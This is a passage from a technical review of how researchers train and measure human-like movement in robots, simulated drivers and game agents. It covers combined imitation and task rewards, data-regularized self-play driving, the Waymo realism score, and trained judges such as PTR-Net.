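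Wang and colleagues tested three skills: walking to a box and jumping onto it, walking to a box and climbing onto it, and climbing down. Each policy learned from one video of a person. They compared these policies with a task-only agent and with ZEST, an existing controller that tracks the reference directly. The table gives success rates from the usual starting position and from altered ones. For the first two skills, the altered starts differed by up to 2 metres forwards or backwards, 1 metre sideways and 45 degrees in direction. The differences were smaller for climbing down.

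| Skill and start | Tracking | Task-only | Combined training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk and jump, usual | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Walk and jump, altered | 17% | 54% | 62% |
| Walk and climb, usual | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Walk and climb, altered | 57% | 53% | 76% |
| Climb down, usual | 90% | 91% | 100% |
| Climb down, altered | 90% | 91% | 98% |

The tracking failures illustrate the timing conflict. When the robot started too close to the box, it sometimes jumped backwards to line up with the reference and lost its balance. The policy from combined training instead skipped the walk and jumped straight away. These success rates aren't comparable with Nedelchev and colleagues' fall rates because this experiment tests recovery from an unexpected starting position rather than from a push.

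The task-only agent succeeded from the usual start but moved aggressively. It often finished the jumping and climbing tasks in about 2 seconds, while the human reference took about 10, and it leapt off a box to get down. The combined policy did at least as well in every row of the table, so the human reference didn't reduce task success here. As with the robot hand's codebook, any gain may come from easier training, because the reference gave the agent frequent feedback.

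Wang and colleagues checked how much each part of the training contributed by removing it:

- Without the goal-only version, success from altered starts fell to 27 percent for jumping and 53 percent for climbing up.
- Without the gradual shift from imitation to goals, the robot never learned to jump or climb onto the box.
- Without imitation, it also failed at both, but it still got down from the box 98 percent of the time from the usual start. Its joint error, the distance from the reference pose, was 16.1, compared with 3.4 for the full method.

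The climbing-down result without imitation is a particularly clear case of an under-specified reward, because the two policies had nearly the same success rate but moved very differently. The reward in that test included penalties for torque and abrupt commands, but at the weights Wang and colleagues used, these didn't produce anything close to the human movement.

The combined policy followed the reference somewhat less closely. From the usual start, its joint error was 2.3 for jumping, compared with 1.6 for tracking, and 3.4 for climbing down, compared with 1.8. From altered starts, its error for climbing up rose from 1.9 to 4.4. It is unclear how much less human-like the motion became, because the measure compares every attempt with the same recording. A person who started right next to the box would also get a high joint error, because they wouldn't walk to it first.

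## Driving among people

A robot hand can open a door even if it moves strangely, but in driving, human-likeness can affect task success itself. Other people on the road decide when to brake or pull out by guessing what the car will do next, and if they guess wrong, they may hit it.

### Conventions learned from copies

Engineers often train driving agents by self-play, in which one policy controls every vehicle in the simulation. The surrounding traffic drives better as the policy improves, and engineers don't have to write a model of other drivers.

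The drawback appears when two cars meet on an unmarked road. Each can swerve to its left or its right, and the reward is 1 for passing and 0 for a crash. Write J(π, ρ) for the average return of policy π when the other car follows policy ρ. Then

J(left, left) = J(right, right) = 1

J(left, right) = J(right, left) = 0

Self-play increases J(π, π), the score a policy gets when paired with itself, and keeping left and keeping right both already get the highest possible score. An agent that learned to keep left will collide with oncoming drivers where people keep right. More self-play can't correct this, because switching sides wouldn't raise the agent's score.

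Other conventions concern distance and timing. An agent surrounded by copies of itself can rely on them to react exactly as it would, so it may pull out into a very small gap. At 15 metres per second, a person who reacts one second later than a copy travels another 15 metres before braking.

### A penalty for departing from human driving

Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) tested a remedy in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*. They used nine-second traffic scenes from a public dataset released by Waymo, a self-driving car company, with 200 scenes for training and 10,000 for testing. Each vehicle starts where the recorded one did and aims for the last point on the recorded path. It receives a reward of 1 if it gets within 2 metres of that point in time and 0 otherwise. The simulator removes any vehicle that crashes or leaves the road.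 The reward has no terms for lanes, speed or distance from other cars.

They first trained a policy by behaviour cloning on 30 minutes of recorded driving. Then they trained a new policy by self-play, with a penalty for departing from the cloned driver. In each state, the penalty is

D = sum over all actions of τ(a) × ln(τ(a) / π(a))

τ(a) is the probability that the cloned driver picks action a, and π(a) is the probability that the agent does. The penalty is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The real agent chooses among 651 combinations of acceleration and steering, but an example with two actions shows how the penalty works. If the cloned driver brakes 90 percent of the time and otherwise keeps going, the penalty is 0 for an agent that does the same, 0.37 for one that brakes half the time and 3.8 for one that brakes 1 percent of the time.

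Training minimises

(1 − λ) × (ordinary reinforcement-learning loss) + λ × D

A weight λ of 0 gives ordinary self-play, and a weight of 1 would make the agent copy the cloned driver. At weights between 0 and 1, the agent can depart from human driving when the reward is large enough, whereas the robot hand's codebook did not allow such departures from human behavior.

The table gives training-scene results for the two extremes and for λ = 0.06, the best of nine weights tried between 0.001 and 0.2. "Among copies" means one policy controls every vehicle, and "beside recorded drivers" means it controls one vehicle while the rest replay their recorded paths.

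| Measure | Task-only (λ = 0) | With penalty (λ = 0.06) | Cloned driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals reached, among copies | 93.4% | 93.4% | 50.2% |
| Collisions, among copies | 4.0% | 3.0% | 14.0% |
| Off road, among copies | 3.1% | 3.5% | 13.1% |
| Goals reached, beside recorded drivers | 72.8% | 83.8% | 51.7% |
| Collisions, beside recorded drivers | 24.2% | 10.1% | 12.0% |
| Deviation from recorded paths | 1.32 | 0.54 | 0.31 |
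| Average speed error | 5.07 | 1.82 | 0.84 |

The two self-play agents seemed to drive equally well among copies of themselves. Among recorded drivers, the task-only agent's collision rate was six times as high as it was among copies. The averages don't show where the crashes happen, because they include the 73 percent of recorded vehicles that never cross another vehicle's path. When paths did cross, the task-only agent crashed 40 to 65 percent of the time, while the agent with the penalty crashed only 5 to 8 percentage points more often than it did among copies.

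On the 10,000 new scenes, the collision rate beside recorded drivers was 27.3 percent without the penalty and 14.7 percent with it. An agent trained with the same reward and no penalty, but beside recorded drivers instead of copies, crashed in 19.5 percent of those scenes. Part of the problem therefore comes from training only with copies.

The penalty slightly lowers task success when agents drive among copies of themselves, which the table doesn't show. Cornelisse and Vinitsky repeated both kinds of self-play ten times on 50 scenes. The agents with the penalty reached 91.1 percent of their goals on average, compared with 93.6 percent for the task-only agents, and they crashed more often (5.0 percent against 3.3). But beside recorded drivers, the penalty raises task success by much more than this. The task-only agent is far from the best policy for traffic it never practised in, so that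 gain isn't a negative reward gap.

Increasing the penalty's weight also made cars leave the road more often, because the cloned driver often did. The recordings contain positions, not pedal and steering movements, so the researchers had to infer the actions and round them to the nearest of the 651 combinations. Replaying these rounded actions took a randomly chosen car off the road 12 percent of the time, so a heavy penalty trains cars to copy mistakes that no human driver made.

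The collision figures are harder to interpret because the recorded drivers follow their old paths even if the agent's car is in the way. The task-only agent also drives fast, because its discount factor of 0.99 reduces the value of reaching the goal to 0.67 after four seconds and 0.45 after eight. Some of its crashes may result from speed alone and not from unfamiliar conventions about who yields. Testing an agent with a speed limit but no human data would help separate these two causes.

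### More practice with the same recordings

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, repeated the experiment with 20 billion steps of self-play instead of 140 million. They also subtracted 1 from the reward whenever the agent collided or left the road. This time they counted collisions the agent caused separately. The table gives results for driving alongside recorded traffic in new scenes.

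| Recorded driving used | Collisions the agent caused | Off road |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% |

Thirty minutes of recordings cut these collisions by two thirds, but more than doubled the rate of leaving the road. If no run had both failures, the combined rate fell only from 2.7 to 2.1 percent. But the remaining collisions were much milder. Of those 62 collisions, 2 percent changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 23 percent of the task-only agent's 213.

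Much of the difference between the agents was speed. The task-only agent finished in 38 steps on average and the one with the penalty in 64. The task-only agent was 13.3 metres from the recorded car's position along the direction of travel, but only 2.4 metres away sideways. The penalty reduced these distances to 5.6 and 1.3 metres.

### Realistic driving without recordings

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy without human driving data, using 1.6 billion kilometres of self-play in their simulator, Gigaflow. The policy beat the previous best results on three driving benchmarks, and they describe its behaviour as naturalistic.

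The reward included much of what Cornelisse and Vinitsky had left out. Besides rewarding agents for reaching goals and avoiding collisions, it rewarded them for staying centred in their lane and aligned with it, and penalised them for running red lights or stop signs and for exceeding limits on acceleration and jerk. The lane terms would settle the earlier example of two cars meeting if the map shows which way each lane runs. The penalties for harsh movement discourage the rushed driving that a discounted goal reward encourages. These terms are human conventions written as formulas and maps instead of learned from recordings.

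Randomisation probably mattered too. Each agent's reward terms had random weights, which it could observe but other agents could not. Some cars drove cautiously, others ran red lights, and a few drove against the traffic. An agent therefore couldn't count on another car to behave as it would, even though the same network controlled both. The simulator also added noise to agents' observations and their cars' movements. Training with this variety teaches an agent to allow for surprising drivers, but doesn't ensure that people can predict what the agent will do.

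The tests don't settle that question either. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues describe them as driving among recorded human drivers, but all three benchmarks used rule-based traffic. On two of them, a formula that keeps a safe gap to the vehicle ahead controlled the other cars, although on one of those two the cars followed paths that people had driven. The policy also averaged 17.5 years of driving between incidents, but it was driving among copies of itself, with less noise and with every agent set to prioritise safety.

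Two later studies suggest that training details matter. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), agents trained for up to 100 billion steps still drove worse in rule-based traffic than among copies of themselves. Adding reward terms for comfort and lane alignment did not remove the problem, and the paper credits Gigaflow's random reward weights with solving it. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes policies built on Gigaflow's ideas and trained on a map of Tartu, Estonia. They fell short of Gigaflow's results, ignored stop signs, exploited the reward at stop lines and relied too heavily on other cars to cooperate.

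Gigaflow's results therefore show that an agent can learn to drive skilfully in simulation without recordings of people, but not that it can do so without human knowledge. Cornelisse and colleagues count nine individually tuned reward terms in Gigaflow and argue that collecting half an hour of recordings takes less work than tuning them. Recordings may also contain habits that nobody thought to write down, such as how long a driver waits before taking a gap.

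### Scoring realism by likelihood

*The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (2023) describes a public contest for simulated traffic and defines realism as matching the full distribution of human behaviour. This is hard to check because each recorded scene has only one outcome, so the contest measures how probable that outcome was under the simulator.

According to Waymo's *Sim Agents*, an entry receives one second of a scene and produces 32 versions of the next eight seconds. A program measures features of the vehicles' motion (such as speed), their interactions (such as distance to the nearest object) and how they follow the map (such as whether they leave the road). For each feature, it sorts the simulated values into bands. The likelihood is the share of values in the same band as the recorded value. If the recorded car was moving at 10 metres per second and half the simulated speeds fall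 in the band containing that speed, the likelihood is 0.5. The final score is a weighted average of the likelihoods for all the features.

The scores below use rules from different years and different sets of scenes, so small differences mean little. The self-play agents in the fourth and fifth rows also received each recorded vehicle's final position.

| Simulated driver | Realism score |
|---|---|
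| Constant velocity | 0.40 |
| Gigaflow | 0.62 |
| SUMO, a rule-based simulator | 0.65 |
| Self-play with a simple reward | 0.68 |
| The same with 30 minutes of recordings | 0.73 |
| SMART, an imitation model | 0.76 |
| SMART-R1 | 0.79 |

The constant-velocity figure comes from *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) and SUMO's from *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025). Gigaflow beat several imitation models, but its score is close to that of hand-written rules, so the score is modest evidence of human-like driving. SMART, trained on 52 days of recordings, scored higher than the self-play agents but caused collisions in 1.6 percent of scenes, compared with 0.7 percent for self-play with 30 minutes of recordings.

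According to Waymo's *Challenges*, Waymo held no formal contest in 2026 but kept the leaderboards open. Wizwand's *Motion Simulation on Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge 2025*, an unofficial list of results up to January 2026, ranks SMART-R1 first with a score of 0.7858 and has ten more entries within 0.005 of it. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* notes that imitation models dominate the top places. Some researchers now train on the score directly. *RLFTSim* (2026) uses it as the reward for reinforcement learning, so an agent can exploit any flaw in the score.

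In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse found several flaws in the score. Collisions and leaving the road make up half of it, and one brief contact counts the same as repeated crashes. The score also ignores when things happen. In a sample of 5,000 scenes, 4.2 percent of the recorded paths contained a collision and 16.3 percent left the road, and Cornelisse attributes nearly all the collisions to labelling errors. A driver that copied every recording exactly but never crashed or left the road would score only 0.72. That would put it 35th of 36 on the leaderboard, though this rank is approximate because the leaderboard uses different scenes.

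Crashing improves the score only if the simulator can predict which recordings contain a crash. If 4 percent of recorded cars crash, a simulator that never crashes has an average collision likelihood of 0.96, while one that crashes in a random 4 percent of its runs averages 0.96 × 0.96 + 0.04 × 0.04, or about 0.92. A model could gain points by predicting the recorded crashes, for example by learning where the map misplaces the kerb.

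### Human driving as a poor standard

Even perfect recordings would contain bad driving. People speed, get tired and misjudge distances, so a safer driver may look less human.

The penalty for departing from the cloned driver applies to improvements and faults alike. Suppose braking is the right response and people brake only 90 percent of the time. An agent that brakes 99.9 percent of the time receives a penalty of 0.37, the same as one that brakes half the time. *TerraZero* (2026) similarly objects that imitation penalties stop self-play from exploring beyond the recorded behaviour.

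A reward for safety can correct some of the faults of imitation. Cornelisse and Vinitsky's agents left the road much less often than the cloned driver because leaving it meant missing the goal. But the reward corrects only the faults it covers, so an agent could still copy a habit of speeding as long as it didn't crash.

One reply is that other road users need a car to be predictable, not to resemble a person in every way. A car that never gets tired is no harder to predict, and one that brakes earlier than most people might even be easier to anticipate. By this standard, an agent should follow human conventions about lanes, gaps and yielding, but it has no reason to copy slow reactions or lapses of attention.

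The two aims still overlap. People who work beside a strange machine every day may learn its habits, but most drivers meet a particular car only once and base their expectations on other drivers. Safety and predictability can conflict, however. On a road where everyone speeds, a car that keeps to the limit may surprise the driver behind it.

Cornelisse defines human-likeness as "blending in", which is closer to predictability than to copying. She proposes treating collisions as a hard constraint instead of part of the realism score, which would then cover ordinary driving, including how cars yield and choose gaps. But comparing those choices with recordings still measures how closely the car resembles human drivers. To measure predictability, researchers would have to test whether people can tell what the car will do next. Cornelisse and Vinitsky suggest having people drive alongside the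 agents in virtual reality, where they could react to the agents.

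## Judges trained to recognise human movement

Having people rate how human agents look is slow. Training produces thousands of versions of a policy, too many to run a rating study for each one. Some researchers have therefore trained judges, which are models that predict whether behaviour looks human, or how human it looks.

### Crossing a video game map

In *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021) built several such judges for a commercial video game. A character starts on an island, jumps across to a map of about 500 by 320 metres and heads for one of 16 possible targets.

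Devlin and colleagues trained two task-only agents. Both earned reward for getting closer to the target and one point for reaching it, and lost one point for falling off the map and 0.01 for every step. The "symbolic" agent received a few numbers, such as its own position and the direction and distance of the target. The "hybrid" agent also received a coarse image showing how far away its surroundings were. The researchers expected the hybrid agent to look more human because people also navigate by sight. Both agents learned to reach the target reliably.

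Sixty Microsoft employees, in two groups of 30, then watched pairs of clips and picked the one they thought more likely to be human. Each person judged six pairs showing a human player and an agent, and four showing the two agents. In the human-agent pairs, the first group saw the hybrid agent and picked the human 84 percent of the time, while the second group saw the symbolic agent and picked the human 77 percent of the time.

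When the two agents appeared side by side, the first group chose the hybrid agent 78 percent of the time and the second group 62 percent. Devlin and colleagues had matched the clips across the groups, so they suspect that people's choices were affected by the other clips they saw. If so, the ratings a judge has to predict depend partly on what else the raters watch.

### Six classifiers

The judges were six neural networks that differed mainly in their input. They trained on 100 recordings of four human players and 198 recordings of the agents, and learned to predict which kind of player had produced each one. They received no human ratings during training.

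The test used the clips from the rating study, which came from three other players and a different saved version of each agent. The agents were new only in a limited sense, since their design and reward were the same. The table shows how often each classifier picked the same clip as most raters, averaged over five training runs. Guessing would score 50 percent.

| Input to the classifier | Human against agent | Agent against agent |
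|---|---|---|
| Positions, one at a time | 85.0% | 47.5% |
| Positions, in sequence | 85.0% | 40.0% |
| Video frames, one at a time | 63.3% | 22.5% |
| Video frames, in sequence | 76.7% | 42.5% |
| Drawing of the whole path from above | 58.3% | 52.5% |
| Whole video compressed into one image | 71.7% | 47.5% |

In every human-agent pair, most of Devlin and colleagues' raters picked the real human, so the first column only measures how well the classifiers recognise human players.

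The last column is the best test of whether the classifiers can predict ratings, and none of them did clearly better than guessing. It covers only eight pairs, so one pair changes a score by 12.5 percentage points. Devlin and colleagues also compared how strongly raters and classifiers favoured each clip, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. For the agent pairs, it averaged between −0.06 and −0.25.

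The classifiers working from positions did best, which surprised Devlin and colleagues. One of them classified each position separately and then took a majority vote over the clip. It had no information about speed, turning or the camera, so it must have learned that people and agents tend to use different parts of the map. That difference is real, but it probably isn't what raters look for, and it wouldn't help the classifier on another map.

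### Recognising people and predicting ratings

A classifier that separates people from machines learns something different from a judge that predicts ratings. Take a perfect classifier trained on equal numbers of human and agent clips. For a movement x, its output is

p_human(x) / (p_human(x) + p_agent(x))

where p_human(x) and p_agent(x) are how often the movement occurs in human clips and in agent clips. If it occurs in 6 of every 1,000 human clips and 2 of every 1,000 agent clips, the output is 0.75. This means that three quarters of the clips with that movement came from people. It says nothing about how human the movement looks.

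The classifier can use any difference between the two sets of clips, even an irrelevant one. In Devlin and colleagues' study, human players had to end each recording by hand, so their character stood still for a moment at the end. The researchers cut the last one to three seconds of those videos. Without that cut, a classifier could have scored very well just by detecting the pause.

The formula also shows why accuracy on known agents may not carry over to new ones. If a new agent moves in a way that neither the people nor the old agents ever did, both frequencies are zero and the formula is undefined. The network still outputs a number, but it was trained on no examples of that movement, so the number may be wrong.

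A judge trained on ratings has the same difficulty with unfamiliar movements, but it at least learns to measure how human a movement looks. If a person imitates a robot, a perfect rating model should give the clip a low score, even though a perfect classifier should label it human.

### An agent without the old faults

In *Navigates Like Me*, Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023) built an agent that would be a hard test for the 2021 classifiers. They watched the two older agents and noted three faults: sudden turns or camera swings, collisions with walls, and unexpectedly slow movement. They gave the new agent the hybrid agent's reward plus a penalty for each fault, and a finer choice of turning angles. All three agents took about 12 seconds on average to reach the target, so the penalties had little or no effect on task success.

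Milani and colleagues then recruited raters online, 50 for each older agent and 92 for the new one. Each rater judged six pairs, each with one human clip and one agent clip. The median rater picked the human 83 percent of the time against either older agent, but only 50 percent of the time against the new one.

Milani and colleagues count an agent as passing the test if the 95 percent confidence interval for the median score includes 50 percent. Only the new agent passed, but the rule is lenient. Each person gave six answers, so each score can change only in steps of about 17 percentage points. Even if raters could pick the human 55 percent of the time, the median would usually still be 50 percent. The fall in the median from 83 to 50 percent is better evidence that the changes worked than the pass is.

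Zuniga, Milani and colleagues (2022), in *How Humans Perceive Human-like Behavior in Video Game Navigation*, had already studied the reasons people gave for hundreds of such judgements. In the later study, Milani and colleagues sorted 395 written explanations by the cues they mentioned. Smoothness of movement was the most common cue, making up about 40 percent of the cues for human-like behaviour and 49 percent of those for behaviour that didn't seem human. Raters also often mentioned whether the character responded sensibly to its surroundings and whether it seemed to know where it was going.

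Raters disagreed about what smoothness meant. The more accurate ones tended to describe smooth movement as human, while the less accurate ones more often took it as a sign of a machine. Experience with video games had no measurable effect on accuracy.

The raters also interpreted the question differently when asked which clip "navigates more like a human would in the real world". One pointed out that a real person would get hurt jumping down from such a height. Another thought a character that bumped into a wall was human, because players do that when they get distracted. Of the 53 explanations that Milani and colleagues checked, 11 were clearly about people playing a game, 2 were about people in the real world, and 40 could have been either. A judge trained on these answers would learn a mixture of the two interpretations.

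### Comparing short stretches of movement

*Human-Like Navigation Behavior* (2022) applied a statistical test instead of a classifier to Devlin and colleagues' recordings. The test cuts each recording into short stretches of movement and compares an agent's stretches with the human ones. It gives a percentage, which is higher when the two sets are more alike. At one setting, the hybrid agent scored about 20 percent and the symbolic agent about 9 percent, which matches the raters' preference. But with only two agents, a random ranking would match that preference half the time.

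Human recordings scored about 90 percent against other human recordings, which was close to the highest possible score because both sets were random samples from the same pool. In a separate maze game, comparing two individual people with each other gave about 70 percent at the same setting. An agent trained by reinforcement learning scored about 74 percent when compared with the two people combined. By this measure, the agent was as close to the two players as they were to each other, but no raters checked whether it looked human.

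### People and robots on the same digital body

Raters can recognise a real robot by its metal shell, however well it moves. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed that clue in *Towards Motion Turing Test*. They used software to estimate the pose in every frame of a video and redraw it on SMPL-X, a plain digital body that was the same for people and robots.

The HHMotion dataset has 1,000 five-second clips covering 15 kinds of action. Half show people, mostly ten volunteers, with some clips from YouTube. The other half show 11 models of humanoid robot. Of these robot clips, 257 show real robots, largely at public events in 2025, and 243 come from simulation.

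The pose software was designed for people. The supplement to *Towards Motion Turing Test* reports that on 50 robot videos with hand-marked joints, the software misplaced the joints by 28 pixels on average, compared with 58 to 66 for three alternatives. Li and colleagues also inspected 1,110 candidate clips and removed those with jitter, distorted bodies or poses that no human could hold. This makes sense when the software is at fault, but some robots can hold such poses, and removing those clips would make the remaining robot clips look more human.

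Thirty students and researchers, all aged 20 to 30, scored every clip from 0 (completely robotic) to 5 (indistinguishable from a human). This took each of them nearly 17 hours. Li and colleagues dropped five raters whose scores were far from the average. The other 25 raters' scores had an average rank correlation of 0.55 with the group's mean scores and typically differed from the mean by about one point.

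Individual raters therefore disagreed quite a lot, and dropping the least typical ones overstates their agreement. The mean rating still varies much less than a single person's rating. If the raters' errors are independent, averaging 25 raters reduces a one-point error to about 0.2.

### Where robots fall short

The table gives the mean scores that Li and colleagues published for 12 of the actions. A dash means that they gave no figure.

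| Action | People | Real robots | Simulated robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumping | 4.43 | 1.20 | 1.97 |
| Boxing | 3.76 | 1.23 | 2.41 |
| Running | 3.73 | 1.47 | 2.45 |
| Table tennis | 4.33 | 2.09 | – |
| Kicking a ball | 3.93 | 1.79 | 2.70 |
| Standing | 3.80 | 1.97 | – |
| Sitting | 4.18 | 2.63 | – |
| Skiing | 3.13 | 1.76 | – |
| Walking | 3.92 | 2.61 | – |
| Dancing | 3.47 | 2.26 | 2.50 |
| Kung fu | 3.60 | – | 2.47 |
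| Waving | 3.70 | – | 3.35 |

Real robots scored worst on jumping, boxing and running, which need fast coordination of the whole body. Li and colleagues rank the actions by the difference between human and robot scores, but the difference can be small even when the robot's score is low. Skiing has one of the smallest differences, partly because the human skiers scored only 3.13. People didn't average 5 on any of these actions, so a robot shouldn't need a 5 to count as human-like.

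Simulated robots scored higher than real ones on every action for which both scores are reported. Li and colleagues recorded the simulated clips from a public set of human motion capture retargeted to robots. These clips show human movement converted to a robot's body, which may be quite different from the movement of a policy trained in simulation. Even so, the simulated jumps scored 1.97, while the human jumps scored 4.43. Some of the real robots' shortfall may therefore come from their proportions and joints, or from the pose software, rather than from how they were controlled.

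The scores also can't be traced to any particular reward. The real robots came from 28 teams, and the study compares how they look but doesn't compare how each team trained them.

Li and colleagues report a separate score for only one robot, XPeng's IRON, which was not in the dataset. Raters gave it 4.36, higher than the average score for people on every action in the table except jumping.

### PTR-Net and the vision-language models

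Li and colleagues then trained a network called PTR-Net to predict the mean rating of a clip. Its input is the sequence of body poses, and it works in three stages:

1. A recurrent network reads the sequence forwards and backwards, so that its description of each moment includes what came before and after.
2. A graph network combines information from different joints and neighbouring moments, which helps it detect whether the arms and legs move together properly.
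3. The last stage gives more weight to the most informative moments and produces a score from 0 to 5.

Training reduces the squared difference between this score and the raters' mean, with a small additional penalty for predictions that fluctuate over time.

Li and colleagues compared PTR-Net with two general-purpose models that accept video and text, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL-Plus. They gave these models videos of the digital body and instructions for scoring its movement. They tried five kinds of instruction, including one with six scored examples and one that asked for separate assessments of fluency, coordination and stability.

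| Judge | Average error | Rank correlation with raters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 1.77 | none (same score for every clip) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, instructions only | 1.31 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoning step by step | 1.60 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, six scored examples | 1.26 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, separate assessments | 1.27 | 0.23 |
| MotionBERT, adapted to the ratings | 0.63 | 0.61 |
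| PTR-Net | 0.58 | 0.68 |

PTR-Net did best, but it was trained on 80 percent of the dataset, while Gemini was given at most six scored examples. MotionBERT, an existing network for human movement, came close to PTR-Net after training on the same ratings. The results therefore show the value of training on ratings more than any general weakness of vision-language models. The models tested were from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

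Much of PTR-Net's correlation of 0.68 could come from separating people from robots, because half the clips show people and people usually score higher. If raters scored every human clip above every robot clip, a judge that gave all the human clips one score and all the robot clips a lower one would have a rank correlation of 0.87, even though it couldn't tell a good robot from a bad one. The actual scores overlap, so such a judge's correlation would be lower here. Li and colleagues would have to report the correlation among robot clips alone to show whether PTR-Net can rank robots. Devlin and colleagues' classifiers failed when they had to compare two agents.

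There is some evidence that PTR-Net does more than recognise people. Li and colleagues asked some volunteers to imitate robots, and the raters' scores for these clips partly overlapped with their scores for real robots. PTR-Net's predictions followed a similar pattern.

The evidence on new robots is weaker. Li and colleagues describe the test set only as 20 percent of the data, so it may contain the same robots and volunteers as the training set. They also tested PTR-Net on an unfamiliar robot, IRON, and it gave a score of 4.25, close to the raters' 4.36. But IRON moves so much like a person that a judge could score it accurately by treating it as a person. Several unfamiliar robots of varying quality would make a better test.

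### Using a judge as a reward

Li and colleagues suggest that PTR-Net could serve as a reward in reinforcement learning. The agent would earn points for the task and extra points for movement that PTR-Net scores highly. Devlin and colleagues recommend against using their own classifiers this way, because an agent can learn to exploit a fixed classifier.

A judge's score is the rating that people would give plus an error, and an agent that maximises the score can raise either part. Suppose people would rate each of 100 gaits 2, and the judge's errors are random with a root-mean-square size of 0.79, as PTR-Net's were on its test clips. On average, the highest-scoring gait would get about 4.0 from the judge, slightly more than people gave human walking, though they would still rate this gait 2. With 1,000 gaits, the top score would rise to about 4.6.

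In practice, some gaits are better than others, and the judge helps to find them. If the true ratings also vary around 2 by a typical 0.79, the gait that the judge rates highest out of 100 gets about 4.8 from the judge and would get about 3.4 from people, so it is a real improvement but the judge overrates it.

Reinforcement learning could make the errors larger than in this example, because it keeps changing the policy in whatever direction raises the score instead of picking from a fixed list. This can lead to movements unlike any in the judge's training data.

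Errors can also come from what the judge's input leaves out. Li and colleagues describe each pose relative to the body itself, which removes the body's position and the direction it faces. If they do this for every frame, a body that holds one pose while toppling over or gliding across the floor gives the same input as one that stands still. PTR-Net would then under-specify the movement in much the same way as a reward for forward speed does.

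One safeguard is to keep collecting human ratings of the agent's latest behaviour and retrain the judge on them. Some imitation methods instead keep retraining a classifier to separate the agent's movements from human ones, which requires no ratings. Christiano and colleagues trained a reward network on people's choices between clips. When they used only comparisons collected at the start, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. That result concerns how well the agent played, but the same problem could affect a judge of human-likeness.

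Another safeguard is a second judge that is not used in training. In the example of 100 equal gaits, a second judge whose errors were unrelated to the first's would give the winning gait about 2 on average, which would reveal the problem. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the second judge would give it about 3. Two judges trained on the same clips with the same pose software are likely to share many errors, so the second should use different data and a different kind of input.

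The final test still needs people whose answers played no part in training, as in Milani and colleagues' study. Their agent's reward consisted of hand-written terms for reaching the target and avoiding the three faults, and the raters saw the agent after training had finished. The agent could not have learned to exploit those raters' mistakes, because it never received reward from them.

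## How to choose and test a measure of human-likeness

Researchers have measured human-likeness in at least seven ways, and an agent can do well on one measure and badly on another.

| Measure | What it measures | Data it needs | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired comparison | Which of two clips people find more human-like | Raters and matched clips | Gives an order, but not how close either clip comes to a real person |
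| Rating scale | How human-like people find a single clip | Raters, a labelled scale and reference clips | Raters use the scale differently, and its labels shift the scores |
| Human-or-machine test | How often people take the agent for a human | Raters and human clips of the same task | Irrelevant clues give the answer away |
| Distance to recordings | How closely a movement matches particular recordings | Human recordings converted to the agent's body | Penalises human ways of moving that the recordings don't contain |
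| Likelihood of human data | How probable recorded human behaviour is under the agent's policy | Many recordings and many simulated runs | Rewards an agent for reproducing errors in the recordings |
| Trained judge | A model's prediction of how people would rate or label a clip | Labelled clips, plus new ratings to check it | Gives unreliable scores to unfamiliar movements |
| Physical proxy, such as jerk or energy | One physical property of the movement | The agent's own movement, plus human values for comparison | Gives good scores to some movements that nobody would make |

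A computer can apply the last four measures to every saved version of a policy, but their scores show how human an agent looks only if someone has checked them against raters' judgments.

The choice also depends on why human-likeness matters. An animated character has to convince an audience, so its final test should use human raters. A simulated driver that helps engineers test self-driving cars has to react as people do, even in ways a viewer couldn't see, so recordings of human drivers are a better standard.

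### The question and the possible answers

In *Demonstration-Guided Deep Reinforcement Learning of Control Policies for Dexterous Human-Robot Interaction*, Christen, Stevšić and Hilliges (2019) trained a simulated robot hand to shake, clap or touch fingers with another hand. They rewarded one version only for ending in the right pose with the right contacts, and rewarded the other for also following recordings of people along the way. The imitation reward made no significant difference to success rates.

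Christen and colleagues then showed 116 people 11 pairs of clips, with one version on each side, and asked which clip in each pair looked more natural. The five possible answers ran from "much more natural" for one clip to "much more natural" for the other, with "both the same" in the middle. The researchers scored the answers from −2 to 2, where positive numbers favour the imitation reward.

| Interaction | Preferred no imitation | Both the same | Preferred imitation | Chose "much more natural" for imitation | Mean score |
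|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand clap | 2% | 3% | 94% | 52% | 1.44 |
| Handshake | 31% | 15% | 54% | 9% | 0.26 |
| Finger touch | 21% | 54% | 25% | 6% | 0.07 |
| Jerky hand clap | 8% | 13% | 79% | 30% | 1.00 |
| Jerky handshake | 66% | 13% | 21% | 5% | −0.64 |

A simple choice between two clips would have hidden some of this. For the finger touch, 55 percent of people with a preference favoured imitation. That figure alone could mean that raters disagreed or that they saw no difference, but the middle option shows that most saw no difference. For the two kinds of hand clap, the same calculation gives similar figures of 98 and 91 percent, but the share who found imitation "much more natural" fell from 52 to 30 percent when the movement was jerky.

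The means are less informative than the full set of answers, because averaging requires treating each step on the scale as the same size. As in the Puppeteer study, the raters saw no human clips.

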